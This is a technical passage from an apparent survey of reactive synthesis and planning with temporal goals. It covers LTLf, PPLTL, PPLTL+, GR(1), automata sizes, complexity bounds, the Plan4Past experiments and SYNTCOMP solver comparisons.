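where Xⁱ stands for *i* nested "next" operators. It is true if there is some # such that, for each *i* up to *n*, the *i*-th digit after it equals the *i*-th digit after the marker. Since Xⁱ takes *i* symbols, the length of the formula grows as 1 + 2 + … + *n*, which is roughly *n*². The goal requires the system to accept if the formula is true and to reject otherwise.

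When the marker arrives, any of the 2ⁿ possible blocks may come next, so the system must have recorded which blocks have appeared. It therefore needs a different memory state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of blocks. If two sets led to the same state, the environment could write a block that is in one set but not the other. The system would give the same answer in both cases, and one answer would be wrong.

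| Block length *n* | Possible blocks | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

A computer needs only 32 bits, one for each possible block, to distinguish 4,294,967,296 states. In general, 2ⁿ bits can distinguish 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For *n* = 20, that is 128 kilobytes, although the number of states has 315,653 digits. A short program can play the game by setting a block's bit when the block appears and looking up the last block's bit at the end. But a synthesis algorithm that represents its strategy as an explicit list of states has to write out all 2 to the power 2ⁿ of them.

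It is not clear whether every realizable formula has a strategy that a reasonably small program can carry out. A memory state never needs more than exponentially many bits, but the rule for choosing the next state might be too complicated for a small program. According to *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012), if every realizable formula had a program at most exponentially larger than the formula, EXPSPACE would equal 2EXPTIME, which nobody has proved. Such programs exist if every problem in EXPTIME has logic circuits of polynomial size, which is also unproved.

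The block example also gives a second reason why the algorithm in the withdrawn note could not work. An accepting run of that algorithm yields a strategy whose only memory is the current set of obligations. For *n* = 20, the formula has on the order of a thousand symbols, so a set of obligations takes at most about that many bits. The strategy needs 1,048,576. (In LTLf, the formula also needs a way to make the environment finish writing, such as a counter, but this adds only polynomially many symbols.)

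*Linear Temporal Logic* attributes the doubly exponential bound mostly to the succinctness of LTL. Kupferman and colleagues note that deciding realizability takes only quadratic time when the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton instead of a formula. The environment is just as adversarial in this case, but the automaton for the block example has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, so the quadratic bound applies to an enormous input.

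The second exponential arises only when the formulas are succinct and the environment can respond. In a predictable world, planning for LTL goals stays in PSPACE even though the formulas are just as succinct, because the planner can use the nondeterministic automaton.

### Separating the world from the goal

De Giacomo and Rubin use the automata to separate the complexity due to the world from the complexity due to the goal in FOND planning with LTLf goals. Translating the whole planning problem into a single LTLf formula and applying synthesis gives a 2EXPTIME upper bound. But because that formula includes the description of the world, the bound suggests that the running time might be doubly exponential in the size of both the world description and the goal.

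Their algorithm handles the domain and the formula separately. It first turns the domain into an automaton with one state for each assignment of the facts, plus a starting state. This automaton is already deterministic, even though an action can have several outcomes, because it reads each action together with its outcome. The algorithm therefore determinizes only the formula's automaton, then combines the two automata and solves the resulting game in time linear in its size. With *n* facts and a goal automaton of *A* states, the game has about 2ⁿ × *A* positions.

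Deciding whether a strong plan exists is therefore EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal. Planning is already EXPTIME-hard in the size of the domain for reachability goals, and the lower bound for the goal comes from LTLf synthesis.

A world of 30 facts has about 1.07 billion states. With a three-state goal automaton, such as the one for "A first, then B, and never C", the game has about 3.2 billion positions, and each additional fact doubles that number. If the goal is the block game, each extra digit in the blocks squares the number of states the goal automaton needs. Going from four digits to five raises it from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion.

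De Giacomo and Rubin state the same split for strong cyclic plans, which rely on fair outcomes. Fairness can be logical, as defined earlier for these plans, meaning that every possible outcome keeps recurring, or probabilistic, meaning that outcomes occur at random. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* points out that the two senses agree for reachability goals but not for temporal goals in general.

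A coin shows how random outcomes differ from logically fair ones. Suppose the state records only the last toss, and the goal is to get three heads in a row. If the tosses are random, an agent that keeps tossing succeeds with probability 1. But the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails, repeated forever, never contains three heads in a row, and it is fair in the logical sense because heads and tails each follow heads infinitely often and each follow tails infinitely often. This example contradicts De Giacomo and Rubin, who treat the two senses of fairness as equivalent. Their algorithm for fair outcomes combines the world with the goal automaton before it applies fairness, so it would find a plan for the coin that is correct only if the tosses are random.

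## Goals written about the past instead of the future

In an unpredictable world, planning for an LTLf goal can take doubly exponential time, because the deterministic automaton for a formula of length *n* can have 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL) avoids automata of that size. Its formulas are evaluated at the last moment of a finite trace and refer back to earlier moments. PPLTL can express the same properties as LTLf, but synthesis and FOND planning are EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL goals and 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf goals.

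The *expressive power* of a goal language is the set of properties its formulas can define, and its *succinctness* is how short those formulas can be. PPLTL and LTLf have the same expressive power, so the gap between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME must come from the length of the formulas.

### Yesterday and since

PPLTL has two basic operators, Y and S, which are the past counterparts of "next" and "until". The other two operators in the table are abbreviations. O p stands for true S p, and H p stands for ¬O¬p.

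| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Y p ("yesterday") | there was a previous moment, and p held then |
| p S q ("since") | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every moment after that |
| O p ("once") | p holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| H p ("historically") | p holds now and held at every earlier moment |

A trace satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula is true at the last moment. The delivery robot's goal of visiting A before B and never entering the charger room becomes

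O inB ∧ H(inB → O inA) ∧ H ¬inCharger.

The robot has been in B, had already been in A whenever it was in B, and has never been in the charger room.

Some rules are easier to state about the past. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio et al., 2020) gives the example that every time you took the bus, you had bought a new ticket beforehand. In PPLTL this is H(ride → Y(¬ride S buy)), which means that at each ride, it was true one moment earlier that you had bought a ticket and not ridden since. The LTLf version needs one condition for the first ride and another for all later ones.

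### One bit per subformula

A planner can evaluate a past formula as the trace grows, without storing the trace. Two rules are enough:

- Y p holds now if p held at the previous moment. At the first moment it is false.
- p S q holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and p S q held at the previous moment.

For the bus rule, the planner has to carry only two bits from one moment to the next. The first records whether the passenger has an unused ticket, which is the value of ¬ride S buy. The second records whether the passenger has ever ridden without one, and the rule holds as long as this bit is "no".

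| Moment | Event | Unused ticket one moment earlier | Unused ticket now | Has ridden without a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buys | no | yes | no |
| 2 | walks | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | rides | yes | no | no |
| 4 | buys | no | yes | no |
| 5 | rides | yes | no | no |
| 6 | rides | no | no | yes |

At moment 2 the ticket bit stays "yes" by the second half of the "since" rule, because the passenger is not riding and the bit was "yes" before. At moment 3 the passenger rides, so neither half applies and the bit becomes "no". The trace satisfies the rule up to moment 5 and violates it from moment 6 on, whatever happens later.

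De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this works for every PPLTL formula, with one stored bit for each subformula that "yesterday" applies to and one for each "since". The possible settings of the bits are the states of an automaton. The old bits and the current facts determine the new bits, so the automaton is deterministic and needs no subset construction. For a formula with *m* subformulas, the automaton has at most about 2ᵐ states, which is a single exponential.

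The rest of the algorithm is the same as for LTLf. The planner combines the automaton with the domain and works backwards from the accepting states. If the domain has *n* facts, the game has about 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ positions, so FOND planning is in EXPTIME in both the domain and the goal.

PPLTL synthesis is EXPTIME-hard because it includes FOND planning for reachability goals, which is EXPTIME-hard. The rules of a planning domain relate each moment only to the one before, so they are easy to write as formulas about the past. For example, H(Y(inHall ∧ eastOpen ∧ goEast) → inCharger) means that going east from the hall through the open door has always taken the robot to the charger room.

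Fuggitti (2020), in *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals*, an extract from a 2018 thesis, claimed only the weaker 2EXPTIME bound for past goals, although he knew that their automata are singly exponential. A planner has to reach some moment at which the past formula is true, which puts an "eventually" in front of the formula, and he did not know how that would affect the difficulty. The "eventually" does not make planning harder, because the agent can stop as soon as the automaton accepts.

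In a predictable world, where LTLf goals do not require determinization, planning is PSPACE-complete for both logics.

### Why future formulas need more than one bit each

The same bookkeeping fails for LTLf, as Aminof and colleagues point out. Consider the goal "be in A at some moment and in the hall at the next", or F(inA ∧ X inHall), and these two histories:

- hall, hall, A
- hall, hall, hall

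Every subformula has the same value in both histories when evaluated from the first moment. In each, the robot starts in the hall and not in A, it is still in the hall at the second moment, and the whole formula is false so far. If the robot is in the hall at the fourth moment, the first history satisfies the goal and the second does not. The current values of the subformulas are therefore not enough to calculate their values after the next moment.

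The past version, O(inHall ∧ Y inA), stores whether the robot was in A one moment ago, which is exactly the missing information.

In general, the value of a past subformula at a given moment is final once that moment arrives, while the value of a future subformula can still depend on what happens later. An automaton for a future formula must therefore track what each earlier moment still requires. These requirements may differ from moment to moment, which causes the second exponential.

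The direction in which a deterministic automaton reads a sequence can make an exponential difference to its size, even for very simple properties. An automaton that reads forwards needs 2,048 states to check "at the charger exactly ten moments before the end". If it reads backwards, the property becomes "at the charger at the eleventh moment", and it needs only 13 states, eleven to count and two for the answer.

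The 2020 survey derives the size of PPLTL automata from a general result that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981. A deterministic automaton equivalent to an alternating automaton with *m* states may need 2 to the power 2ᵐ states, but one that accepts the reversed traces needs only 2ᵐ. Replacing every past operator in a PPLTL formula with its future counterpart gives an LTLf formula of the same length that is true of the reversed traces. The alternating automaton for this LTLf formula is about as large as the formula, and reversing its traces gives back the original ones, so the PPLTL formula has a deterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length.

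### Where the saving is paid for

A small automaton for every past formula means that some properties have no short past formula. Suppose the goal is to end in a situation that has occurred before, so that all *n* facts have the same values at the last moment as at some earlier one. With "last" as an abbreviation for ¬X true, an LTLf formula for this is

F(¬last ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ F(last ∧ pᵢ))).

Its length is proportional to *n*, because F(last ∧ pᵢ) has the value of pᵢ at the last moment wherever the planner evaluates it.

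A deterministic automaton for this goal has to store which of the 2ⁿ possible situations have occurred, just as the system in the block game had to remember which blocks it had seen. The automaton needs at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states to do this. A PPLTL formula with *m* subformulas has a deterministic automaton with at most about 2ᵐ states, so a PPLTL formula for this goal needs at least about 2ⁿ subformulas.

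With 20 facts, the LTLf formula has 20 short conditions, while any PPLTL formula needs about a million subformulas. One that works lists every situation *c* separately and says "*c* holds now and held before":

⋁ over all *c* of (*c* ∧ Y O *c*).

Switching between these two formulas gives a planner no advantage. The time bound is doubly exponential in a short input with the LTLf formula, and singly exponential in an exponentially long input with the PPLTL formula. Either way, the deterministic automaton for the goal has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. PPLTL changes the complexity class partly by making hard inputs longer, as writing a number in unary did for plan length.

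This can happen even when the number of facts is fixed. The block game needs as many states and uses a fixed set of symbols.

### Neither logic is always shorter

*LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) shows that some goals have exponentially shorter formulas in PPLTL than in LTLf, while for others the reverse is true. Complexity is measured relative to formula length, but PPLTL formulas are not always longer, so length alone doesn't explain PPLTL's lower complexity class.

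Their example in favour of the past is the reverse of the goal above: some later moment has the same facts as the first. With "start" for ¬Y true, a PPLTL formula for it is

O(¬start ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(start ∧ pᵢ))),

which again grows in proportion to *n*. To show that LTLf has no short equivalent, suppose that ψ were one. Then F ψ would be a short formula for "some two moments have the same facts", because "eventually" lets the comparison start at any moment. Its negation, ¬F ψ, would be a short formula for "no situation ever repeats".

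Any automaton for this last property, even a nondeterministic one, needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. For any set of situations, one trace can list the set and a second trace can list all the remaining situations. The two traces joined together contain no repeat, so the automaton accepts them. If accepting runs for two different sets were in the same state after reading the first trace, the automaton would also accept each set followed by the other set's remainder, and at least one of these combinations contains a repeat. Each set therefore needs its own state. Since an LTLf formula of length *m* has a nondeterministic automaton of size at most exponential in *m*, the length of ψ must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

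In the published proof, Artale and colleagues claim that even "some two moments have the same facts" requires a nondeterministic automaton of doubly exponential size. This is false, because an automaton with only 2ⁿ + 2 states can guess the first of the two moments, store its facts and wait for a match. Their theorem still holds, because the bound is correct for the negation of this property, and negating an LTLf formula adds only one symbol.

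Translating from either logic to the other therefore takes at least exponential time in the worst case. The best known algorithms are triply exponential, and nobody knows where between these bounds the true complexity lies. For LTL formulas whose only temporal operators are "next" and "eventually", *A Singly Exponential Transformation of LTL[X, F] into Pure Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) gives a singly exponential algorithm, and *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems* (2024) shows that no algorithm can do better in general.

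Translating an arbitrary LTLf goal with the known algorithms could take longer than planning for it directly, so PPLTL is useful mainly to people who can write their goals in it from the start. Many common goals are short in both logics. De Giacomo and colleagues list translations for standard constraints from planning and from business processes, including these:

| Requirement | LTLf | PPLTL |
|---|---|---|
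| a happens at some point | F a | O a |
| b happens whenever a does, at the same moment or later | G(a → F b) | ¬(¬b S (a ∧ ¬b)) |
| b happens only immediately after a | ¬b ∧ G(X b → a) | H(b → Y a) |

### Extending the past to infinite traces

PPLTL describes finite traces, so it cannot express "keep returning to the charger forever". Aminof and colleagues extend it to infinite traces in a logic called PPLTL+, which adds statements about which of a trace's *prefixes*, or finite beginnings, satisfy a past formula.

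| Formula | Which non-empty prefixes must satisfy Φ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∃Φ | at least one | ∃ inB: reach room B |
| ∀Φ | all | ∀(eastOpen ∨ westOpen): one door is always open |
| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many | ∀∃ inCharger: keep returning to the charger |
| ∃∀Φ | all but finitely many | ∃∀ inCharger: go to the charger eventually and stay |

Formulas can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". The robot must keep returning to the charger if people obey the regulation, so its full specification is ∀(eastOpen ∨ westOpen) → ∀∃ inCharger. "Every call eventually gets an answer" becomes ∀∃ ¬(¬answer S (call ∧ ¬answer)), which requires infinitely many moments with no unanswered call.

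PPLTL+ can define exactly the same properties as LTL. This follows from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's 1990 classification of temporal properties. They showed that every LTL property can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from statements that infinitely many prefixes satisfy some past formula.

The synthesis algorithm has four steps:

1. Build the deterministic automaton for each past formula.
2. For ∃Φ, make every accepting state permanent, so that one success counts forever. For ∀Φ, make every rejecting state permanent, so that one failure does.
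3. Run all the automata side by side. At each moment, record which of them are in a *marked* state. For ∃∀Φ the marked states are the rejecting ones, and for the other three they are the accepting ones.
4. Solve a game in which the winner depends on which automata are in marked states infinitely often.

For ∃∀ inCharger, the automaton only has to track whether the robot is at the charger now, and the system wins if the robot is away from the charger at only finitely many steps. This algorithm never has to determinize an automaton for infinite traces, unlike the classical algorithm for LTL.

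Running automata with 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ states side by side gives 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ combinations, so the game's size stays singly exponential in the length of the whole formula. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the number of positions and exponential in the number *k* of past formulas. One method converts it into a parity game, which multiplies the number of positions by *k*! × *k* and uses 2*k* colours. Three past formulas give 18 times as many positions and six colours. The total time is still singly exponential, and PPLTL+ synthesis is EXPTIME-complete.

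Aminof and colleagues hold the set of facts fixed and leave it out of their measure of size. With *a* facts, each step of the trace has 2ᵃ possible settings, so this omission could hide a large amount of computation. The EXPTIME upper bound still holds, because a formula cannot mention more facts than it has symbols, which makes the number of settings at most exponential in its length.

LTLf+ uses the same four statements about prefixes as PPLTL+, but with LTLf formulas inside. It has the same expressive power as PPLTL+ and LTL. The same synthesis algorithm works, but the automata built in its first step can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete.

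LTLf+ is harder than LTL when the system controls everything. The problem is then to decide whether any trace satisfies the formula, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL and EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+.

| Language for infinite traces | Does any trace satisfy the formula? | Can a system realize it? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTLf+ | EXPSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
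| PPLTL+ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

LTL, LTLf+ and PPLTL+ define the same properties. For LTL, a machine can guess which obligations to meet and when, because the guesses only have to be right for one trace. In LTLf+, the formula ∀Φ requires every prefix of the trace to satisfy Φ, and a guess that is right for one prefix may be wrong for the prefix that ends a step later. The machine therefore has to track the state of a deterministic automaton, and writing down one state can take exponentially many bits. For PPLTL+, a state takes about one bit per subformula.

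Some properties are shorter to write in LTL and others in PPLTL+. Aminof and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Nicolas Markey that PPLTL+ formulas can be exponentially shorter than their LTL equivalents. They infer that some LTL formulas have no short PPLTL+ equivalents, because short translations would make LTL synthesis easier than its known complexity allows. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies the two new logics to worlds in which outcomes have known probabilities.

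### Turning past goals into ordinary ones

The update rules also make it simple to use existing planning programs, which accept only reachability goals. De Giacomo and colleagues add the stored bits to the world as new facts and give every action the same extra effects, which set each new fact's next value according to the two rules. The new goal is that the past formula is true in the current state.

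The robot's goal "A before B, and never the charger room" needs four new facts:

- whether it has been in A,
- whether it has been in B,
- whether it has ever been in B without having been in A,
- whether it has been in the charger room.

The number of facts describing the world grows from six to ten, and the robot's actions are otherwise the same. The task description stays short because rules derive the value of each subformula from the current and stored facts.

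The new task has a solution exactly when the original has one, and the same construction works for plans in predictable worlds, strong plans and strong cyclic plans. The bits provide the memory that a temporal goal requires, so a policy that looks only at the current state of the enlarged world corresponds to a history-dependent strategy in the original one.

Of the translations for LTLf goals discussed earlier, Baier and McIlraith's adds one fact for each state of an automaton that can be exponentially large, and Torres and Baier's adds bookkeeping actions that make plans longer. The PPLTL translation adds at most one fact per temporal subformula and no actions.

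De Giacomo and colleagues implemented it in a program called Plan4Past and passed the resulting tasks to two existing planners, Fast Downward for predictable worlds and MyND for unpredictable ones. They allowed each run 300 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory.

Their first experiment measured how much running time the translation itself adds. They took competition tasks with ordinary reachability goals, rewrote each goal as "the goal has held at some point", and compared running times with and without the translation. There were 102 tasks from the blocks world, 150 about elevators, 30 from a blocks world with unreliable moves, and 40 from Triangle Tireworld, in which a car may get a flat tyre on the way. In all four domains, the translated tasks took only slightly longer, and in the blocks world the gap did not widen as the tasks got harder.

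The second experiment used temporal goals and two rival translators. FOND4LTLf, which grew out of Fuggitti's thesis, accepts both logics, while LTLFOND2FOND accepts only LTLf. Both translators build the goal's automaton explicitly. The goals were to stack blocks in a given order, serve every elevator passenger, and visit places in the Tireworld in a given order.

| World | Goal of fixed length, growing world | Growing goal |
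|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | Plan4Past and FOND4LTLf unaffected by size, LTLFOND2FOND slower | both rivals time out far earlier than Plan4Past |
| Elevators | Plan4Past unaffected, both rivals slower | both rivals time out far earlier than Plan4Past |
| Blocks world with unreliable moves | Plan4Past well ahead of LTLFOND2FOND and sometimes ahead of FOND4LTLf | well ahead of LTLFOND2FOND, about level with FOND4LTLf |
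| Triangle Tireworld | few tasks solved by any method | few tasks solved by any method |

In the first two worlds, the fixed goals involved three blocks or three passengers, and the growing goals involved up to 20. For 20 elevator passengers, an explicit automaton has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, one for each set of passengers already served, whereas Plan4Past adds 20 facts. With Plan4Past, the planner often examined the same number of states as for the original task, which fits the explanation that extra actions slow the competing methods down.

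The tests in unpredictable worlds covered only strong cyclic plans. No benchmarks with general PPLTL goals existed, so De Giacomo and colleagues wrote their own. They chose goals that are short in both logics because LTLFOND2FOND could not have run otherwise. They could not include the programs of Baier and McIlraith or of Torres and Baier, which were no longer available online.

Because of that choice of goals, the experiments do not test the exponential gap between the two logics. The automaton for serving 20 passengers has about a million states whether the goal is written with "eventually" or "once", and the automaton for stacking blocks in a given order is small in both cases. Plan4Past is fast on these tasks because it never writes out the automaton.

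## Restricted goal languages and how solvers perform

PPLTL reduces the complexity of synthesis from 2EXPTIME to EXPTIME by changing how people write goals, and it can still express everything that LTLf can. Another way to reduce the complexity is to exclude some goals from the language. The best-known such language is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) names GR(1) and LTLf as the two major successes in the field.

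### Assumptions and guarantees

A GR(1) specification has one list of rules for the environment and one for the system. Each list can contain conditions on the first moment, conditions that relate each moment to the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The last group has the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ),

which means that if every assumption aᵢ holds infinitely often, so does every guarantee bⱼ. Each aᵢ and bⱼ is a plain condition on a single state. The delivery robot's specification fits: the regulation about the two doors is a rule for the environment, and G F charger is a guarantee.

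A GR(1) solver does not need an automaton for the goal. The game's positions are the possible settings of the variables, and the rules about successive moments determine the legal moves. At each moment, the environment sets the inputs before the system sets the outputs.

The algorithm has three nested loops. For each guarantee bⱼ, it keeps a set Zⱼ of states from which the system might be able to win. At first, Zⱼ contains every state.

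1. Start a new set W with the states where bⱼ holds and from which the system can force the next state into the Z of the next guarantee. (After the last guarantee comes the first.)
2. Add every state from which the system can force the next state into W.
3. For each assumption aᵢ, add the largest group of states where aᵢ is false and from which the system can force the next state to be in the group or in W.
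4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing, then replace Zⱼ by W.
5. Do this for every guarantee, and start over until none of the sets Zⱼ changes.

Step 3 is correct because a play that stays in the group forever violates aᵢ, so the system does not have to meet its guarantees. To find the group, the algorithm starts with all states where aᵢ is false and repeatedly removes those from which the system cannot force the next state as required.

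Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed that GR(1) synthesis takes time roughly cubic in the number of game states. That number is exponential in the number of variables, so the problem is in EXPTIME. It is also EXPTIME-hard, and therefore not in P, because GR(1) can describe a FOND task with a reachability goal. In this encoding, the rules describe the actions and their outcomes, a flag turns on permanently when the agent reaches the goal, and the guarantee is G F flag.

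### An arbiter for two clients

An arbiter decides which of several clients may use a shared device, such as a printer. Client *i* sets rᵢ for as long as it wants or uses the printer, and the arbiter sets gᵢ for as long as client *i* has it. The rules are:

- A waiting client keeps asking: G((rᵢ ∧ ¬gᵢ) → X rᵢ).
- The arbiter never gives the printer to both clients, or to a client that isn't asking.
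- The arbiter does not take the printer from a client that is still using it: G((gᵢ ∧ X rᵢ) → X gᵢ).
- Assumption: no client keeps the printer forever, G F ¬gᵢ.
- Guarantee: no client waits forever, G F (¬rᵢ ∨ gᵢ).

These rules leave eight states. For the guarantee to client 2, the algorithm adds all of them to W:

| States | Why the algorithm adds them |
|---|---|
| Client 2 is not asking (3 states) or has the printer (2 states) | The guarantee holds there |
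| Client 2 is waiting and nobody has the printer (2 states) | The arbiter can give it to client 2 next |
| Client 2 is waiting and client 1 has the printer (1 state) | If client 1 lets go, the arbiter gives the printer to client 2. If it never does, the assumption fails |

The same holds for client 1, so the algorithm stops after one round, and the arbiter wins from every state. Its strategy needs one bit of memory to record whose turn it is. In general, the strategy pursues the guarantees in rotation and only has to store which one is next.

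Without the two assumptions, client 1 could take the printer and keep it. The algorithm then finds seven states for client 1 but only three for client 2 in the first round, and none for either in the second, so no arbiter exists.

With *k* clients, the rules allow 2ᵏ × (1 + k/2) states, which is 6,144 for 10 clients, 11.5 million for 20 and 17 billion for 30. A running time polynomial in these numbers is far better than 2EXPTIME, but each new client still more than doubles the number of states.

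In 2007, Roderick Bloem, Barbara Jobstmann and colleagues used GR(1) to synthesize an arbiter for AMBA AHB, the chip designer ARM's standard for connecting up to 16 components that compete for one bus. One of their assumptions has the form G F ready, which means that the component answering a transfer must eventually report that it has finished, since it could otherwise block the bus forever. They presented the arbiter and a buffer as the first industrial examples built automatically from a specification. The circuits were larger than hand-designed ones.

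### What GR(1) cannot state

A GR(1) formula requires the system to meet its guarantees only if every assumption holds. Suppose a client never releases the first of two printers. One assumption has failed, so the arbiter may also ignore everyone waiting for the second. A separate guarantee for each printer, (G F a₁ → G F b₁) ∧ (G F a₂ → G F b₂), would avoid this, but no GR(1) formula expresses it.

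GR(1) also cannot combine a promise to stay somewhere with a promise to keep doing something, as in F G charger ∧ G F report. (On its own, F G charger does fit, as "if the robot is away from the charger infinitely often, then false".)

Some goals that GR(1) does not allow directly can be expressed by adding variables. For example, "every call eventually gets an answer" is written G(call → F answer), and GR(1) does not allow an F nested in this way. A new variable *pending* can turn on at a call and off at an answer, and the guarantee becomes G F ¬pending. This is the same bookkeeping used for PPLTL, so the conditions in a GR(1) specification can be any formulas about the past. Each stored bit doubles the number of game states.

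The value of an added output variable can depend on past events but not on future ones. Suppose a technician may take the robot out of the charger room once, at any time or never. The robot can achieve F G charger by going back afterwards. One could try to express this goal as a guarantee about recurring events by adding an output *settled*, with the rule G(settled → (charger ∧ X settled)) and the guarantee G F settled. But the robot cannot safely switch *settled* on until the technician has come, which may never happen. The new specification is therefore unrealizable, although the original goal is achievable.

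Extra variables can also encode a deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula, but they do not reduce its number of states. The automaton for the block game with blocks of ten digits has at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so encoding it takes at least 1,024 variables.

### Other restricted languages

In work first published in 2001, Rajeev Alur and Salvatore La Torre examined which operators make LTL games hard to solve. Their games take place on an explicit graph, and the goals combine formulas built from a small set of operators.

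| Operators allowed in the formulas | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|
| "eventually", "and" | PSPACE-complete |
| "eventually", "and", "next" | EXPTIME-complete |
| "eventually", "and", "next", "or" | EXPSPACE-complete |
| All of LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The difficulty depends on both the size of the deterministic automaton and how long a path through it can be before repeating a state. The automaton for serving 20 elevator passengers, for example, has 2²⁰ states but changes state at most 20 times, because a passenger who has been served stays served. An algorithm can explore such short paths one at a time in polynomial memory.

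Adding "or" makes the automaton doubly exponential, because the block game then becomes expressible:

F(# ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁..ₙ ((Xⁱ 0 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ 1)))).

However, the automaton's record of which blocks have appeared can grow at most 2ⁿ times, so its paths are only exponentially long and exponential memory is enough.

Another option is to allow only *safety* goals, which require that something never happens, or only *co-safety* goals, which a finite part of the trace can permanently satisfy. The two are equally hard if the system and environment swap roles, because the system can guarantee a safety goal exactly when the environment cannot force its violation. If the condition Φ is about the past, as in the PPLTL+ formulas ∀Φ and ∃Φ, synthesis is in EXPTIME.

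With future operators, the answer is in dispute. Noel Arteche and Montserrat Hermo argued in 2024 that realizability for the safety fragment of LTL is EXPTIME-complete, against an earlier conjecture of 2EXPTIME-completeness. This is hard to reconcile with the proof that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, in which the environment may object to a cell that the system wrote wrongly. Safety goals seem to be able to express that construction. They may use the weak "until", p W q, which is also true if q never happens and p holds forever. The formula can then compare digit *j* of an earlier cell with

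¬objection W (objection ∧ digitⱼ),

which says that digit *j* is 1 at the first objection, if there is one. The requirement that the machine eventually accepts is not a safety goal, but one can replace it by the requirement that the machine never accepts and swap the players' choices. This encodes the complement of the original problem, which is just as hard for 2EXPTIME. Since EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME differ, the encoding and the new upper bound cannot both be correct.

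### Solvers for the full language

Researchers compare solvers at SYNTCOMP, an annual reactive synthesis competition. In 2025 its LTL benchmark had 1,585 specifications. Some tools only decide whether a specification is realizable, and others also build the system, which may be a *Mealy machine*, an explicit list of memory states with an output for each input, or a circuit of logic gates and one-bit memory cells.

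The solver Strix won the LTL tracks from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. SemML won the realizability track in 2024, and ltlsynt, which belongs to the automata library Spot, won the LTL tracks in 2025. The 2025 result is weak evidence of which algorithm is better. According to Duret-Lutz and colleagues, who develop ltlsynt, SemML failed on at least 50 specifications because its start-up script passed each formula on the command line, which has a length limit.

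In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) ran a new version of their own tool and its rivals on all 1,585 specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The table shows how many each tool solved.

| Tool | Decided realizability | Built a Mealy machine | Built a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
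| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML 2.0 decided 89 percent of the specifications. The differences between tools look small because most specifications are either easy for every tool or too hard for all of them. Every tool solved 924 in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. On tasks where at least one tool took more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 built circuits about 2.6 times as fast as Strix on average and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt. Its circuits were about as small as Strix's. A faster setting that skips the most computationally intensive minimization produced 1,392 circuits, but they were larger.

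SemML uses the classical method but does not build the whole parity automaton first. Each automaton state is labeled with LTL formulas that describe what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The solver can compute a state's successors from this label alone, so it builds part of the automaton, checks whether that part already decides the game, and continues only if necessary. Křetínský and colleagues trained a machine-learning model only on synthetic formulas. The model uses the labels to predict which moves are likely to win. A wrong prediction slows the solver but cannot make the answer wrong, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

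### Solvers for obligations, LTLf+ and PPLTL+

Many practical specifications do not need the full method. An *obligation* combines safety and co-safety goals with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "if the doors obey the regulation at every moment, the robot eventually reaches B" is an obligation, but "keep returning to the charger" is not. Of the 959 different formulas that Duret-Lutz and colleagues collected from SYNTCOMP, at least 262 are obligations and another 401 are not. Their program could not classify the remaining 296 because it exceeded 60 seconds or hit another error. Of the 55 specification patterns in a well-known collection by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, 40 are obligations.

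The deterministic automaton for an obligation can be *weak*, meaning that no loop in it contains both accepting and rejecting states. Every infinite run therefore ends up staying among accepting states or among rejecting ones, so the solver can work backwards through groups of states that can all reach one another. In an accepting group, the system wins if it can keep the play there or force it into a winning state in a later group. In a rejecting group, it wins only if it can force the play into a winning state in a later group. This takes time linear in the size of the game. The solver can also minimize a weak automaton efficiently, which is not generally possible for automata on infinite traces.

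Duret-Lutz and colleagues built this method into Spot and tested it on the 108 SYNTCOMP specifications that are obligations by their syntax alone, leaving out two trivial ones. They report running times instead of how many specifications each tool solved. The new version of ltlsynt was substantially faster than the old one. SemML 1.0 did badly, but much of its time went into starting up and loading its machine-learning models, an overhead that matters most on easy tasks.

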